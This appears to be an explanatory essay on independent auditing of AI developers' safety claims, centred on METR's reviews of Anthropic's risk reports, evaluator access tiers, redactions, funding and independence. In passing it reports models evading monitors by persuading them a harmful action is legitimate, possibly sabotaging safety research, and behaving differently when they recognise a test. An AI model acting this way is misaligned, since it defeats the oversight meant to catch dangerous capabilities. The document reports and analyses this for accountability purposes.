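Some AI developers let outsiders review their safety claims before or after publication, though nobody assigns them auditors at random. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that as of July 15 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

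Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

On METR's account, the risk was no higher than Anthropic said, but there were good grounds to be suspicious of Anthropic's argument. The reason the risk was low affects what to expect from the next model. Safeguards might go on keeping it low as models improve, but if it was low because of the models' limitations, the reassurance will no longer hold once those limitations disappear. Someone who distrusted Anthropic because it sells the models might have guessed that the risk was higher than it said. Simply taking 10 or 20 points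 off everything the company publishes could not have shown that reader whether the problem was in the conclusion or the argument.

The review also identified weak steps in Anthropic's argument, several of which the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access*. Anthropic had used a benchmark of models' ability to hide what they are doing to estimate whether they could evade its internal monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this a poor substitute because it left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models had since used in real incidents. Some of the incidents were also of a kind that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on its whole argument.

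The reviewers saw examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and how its monitoring had responded. This material led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways models might sabotage safety research were more likely. They recommended publishing four of the withheld items. Readers of the public version could have suspected that it omitted something unfavourable, but they could not have known what it was or which conclusion it affected.

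METR had found a different weakness in the previous report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) then updated its review in anticipation of changes that Anthropic planned to make to the report. During an earlier review, METR's questions had helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about a training method that might make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Unlike a discount, which protects only the reader who applies it, an outside check can also lead the developer to correct the work.

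### What outside testers may see and publish

Outsiders could learn much less from METR's reviews if Anthropic had altered them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues write that it made no redactions, and that in response to its comments they changed only minor wording and improved the method of an experiment. Anthropic's willingness to let such a critical review appear is a point in its favour, but does not show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

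In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Akinai, six people got company computers, desks and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of its models' internal design. It sorts outside evaluators into three levels:

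| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic thinks a narrow study needs | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Anything outside agreed confidential categories, plus their opinion of any redactions |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The same as at level 2 |

Anthropic cannot block publication at the two higher levels, but it has the final say on whether a fact belongs to a confidential category. Its redactions can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic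 had made redactions, and list in general terms what was missing.

The redactions may be justified, since publishing the details could intensify a race between developers. But they leave readers with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence, as in Yudkowsky's example of the geologist who gives no reasons. Readers therefore have to consider the source when judging METR's claims, as well as Anthropic's.

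Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify many people with such ties from auditing a friend's company. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic cites bank examiners as a precedent for evaluators who work inside a company, but bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

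METR's critical findings are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but they can't show whether it would have been harsher without the ties. Lawrence Chan, who used to work there, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester could do that without falsifying anything, by choosing gentler wording or postponing an awkward question.

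Testers with less privileged access have more basic problems. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that they share a connection with strict usage limits. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that June, it used an ordinary developer interface and had a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on what Anthropic had told it, METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks and scoring in such a test are independent of the developer, but some of the evidence still comes from the developer.

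Using independent testers also doesn't stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, which would mislead an honest developer and a hostile campaign group alike. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that this behaviour has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

### Who pays, and what counts as independent

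Anthropic's criteria for independence include that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or for their operations. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models and test its safeguards, and Akinai reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture could survive losing one client, but the team that does the work might not, so an evaluator could meet these criteria and still face the kind of pressure that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

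Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It says the money should eventually come from governments or from a fund with several contributors, though neither arrangement exists yet. Such a fund would resemble the central fund in Gujarat. In the meantime, Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofit evaluators cover some of the costs themselves. That would remove the payment, but the evaluators would still need access, which the company controls.

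Other organisations have proposed common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published one that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, works on how others should audit models and does not test them itself. It proposes four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing up to checks strict enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. Such a scale would help readers, because a company can currently describe both a few days of testing and months of inside access as "independent evaluation".

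Illinois will be the first American state to make audits compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that dislikes an auditor's findings will no longer be able to end audits altogether, but it could still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year if it is free to choose. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that Illinois would get more truthful reports if the state assigned the auditors, paid them from a common levy, and had someone else repeat part of their work.

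Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would rely less on rules about who the evaluators are. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that outside scientists can judge whether they did the work well. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. This applies the content-first argument to evaluators, and it is persuasive wherever the evidence can be published. She concedes that companies' trade secrets make perfect transparency impossible. METR's November assessment, which appeared six weeks after she wrote, was heavily redacted.

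### Questions that an audit can settle

An auditor with enough access can settle many of the questions that make readers suspicious of a developer, because the answers are in the developer's records or in the behaviour of its models.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the published score accurate? | A rerun with the same model, tools and computing budget |
| Did the developer leave out unfavourable runs? | A complete log of its tests |
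| Did it follow its own safety framework? | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Does the framework cover the right risks? | An argument about what could go wrong |
| Are its thresholds in the right place? | An estimate of the danger, and a decision about how much to accept |

Once a trustworthy auditor has answered any of the first three questions, the developer's stake hardly matters to that answer. Compliance is the hardest of the three to check, because a promise has to be precise before anyone can say whether a company kept it. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for outsiders to verify or disprove. Even when a threshold is formal, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was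 low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A compliance audit doesn't test whether the standard itself is right. In Gujarat, the auditors measured emissions against a limit that the plants had not chosen. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its own policy since the previous risk report, and the company wrote both versions, whether or not the new one is better. An auditor could find that a model was safely below the threshold without judging whether the threshold was in the right place.

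### Why provenance still matters for risks and thresholds

The choice of risks is partly open to outside criticism. Anthropic claims in its report that its list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. Jurkovic and colleagues recommended adding the possibility that AI undermines the company's internal decisions about safety, and readers can judge that suggestion on its merits. But a reviewer who finds no gaps has not proved that the list is complete, and reviewers who share the company's background may overlook the same dangers. So it is still useful to know where the list came from, because that suggests where to look for gaps and who might see them.

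Thresholds are more difficult because they combine a fact with a choice. The probability that a model will cause a disaster is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, but the probability at which a company should hold the model back depends on what people stand to gain and lose.

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by releasing a model and lose $10 billion if the model caused a disaster. Considering only its own interests, it would release the model if the chance of disaster was below 10 per cent. Suppose also that society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $5 billion from the release and lose $500 billion in a disaster. The release would then be worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster was below 1 per cent. Both sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about the threshold by a factor of ten, without either having made a mistake that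 rerunning the tests or checking the logs could reveal.

It is also easier to predict how a developer's interests would bias its safety framework than its public warnings, which might help or hurt its business. A strict threshold in its own framework mainly restricts its own products, so any bias is likely to be towards leniency. The exception is a threshold that the developer wants the law to impose on everyone, because it may prefer one that its competitors will cross first.

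If the developer published its reasons, readers could judge its estimate of the danger, but they could still reasonably object to the developer deciding how much risk other people should bear. Legislators could set the threshold instead, and auditors would then check developers against a limit the developers had not written.
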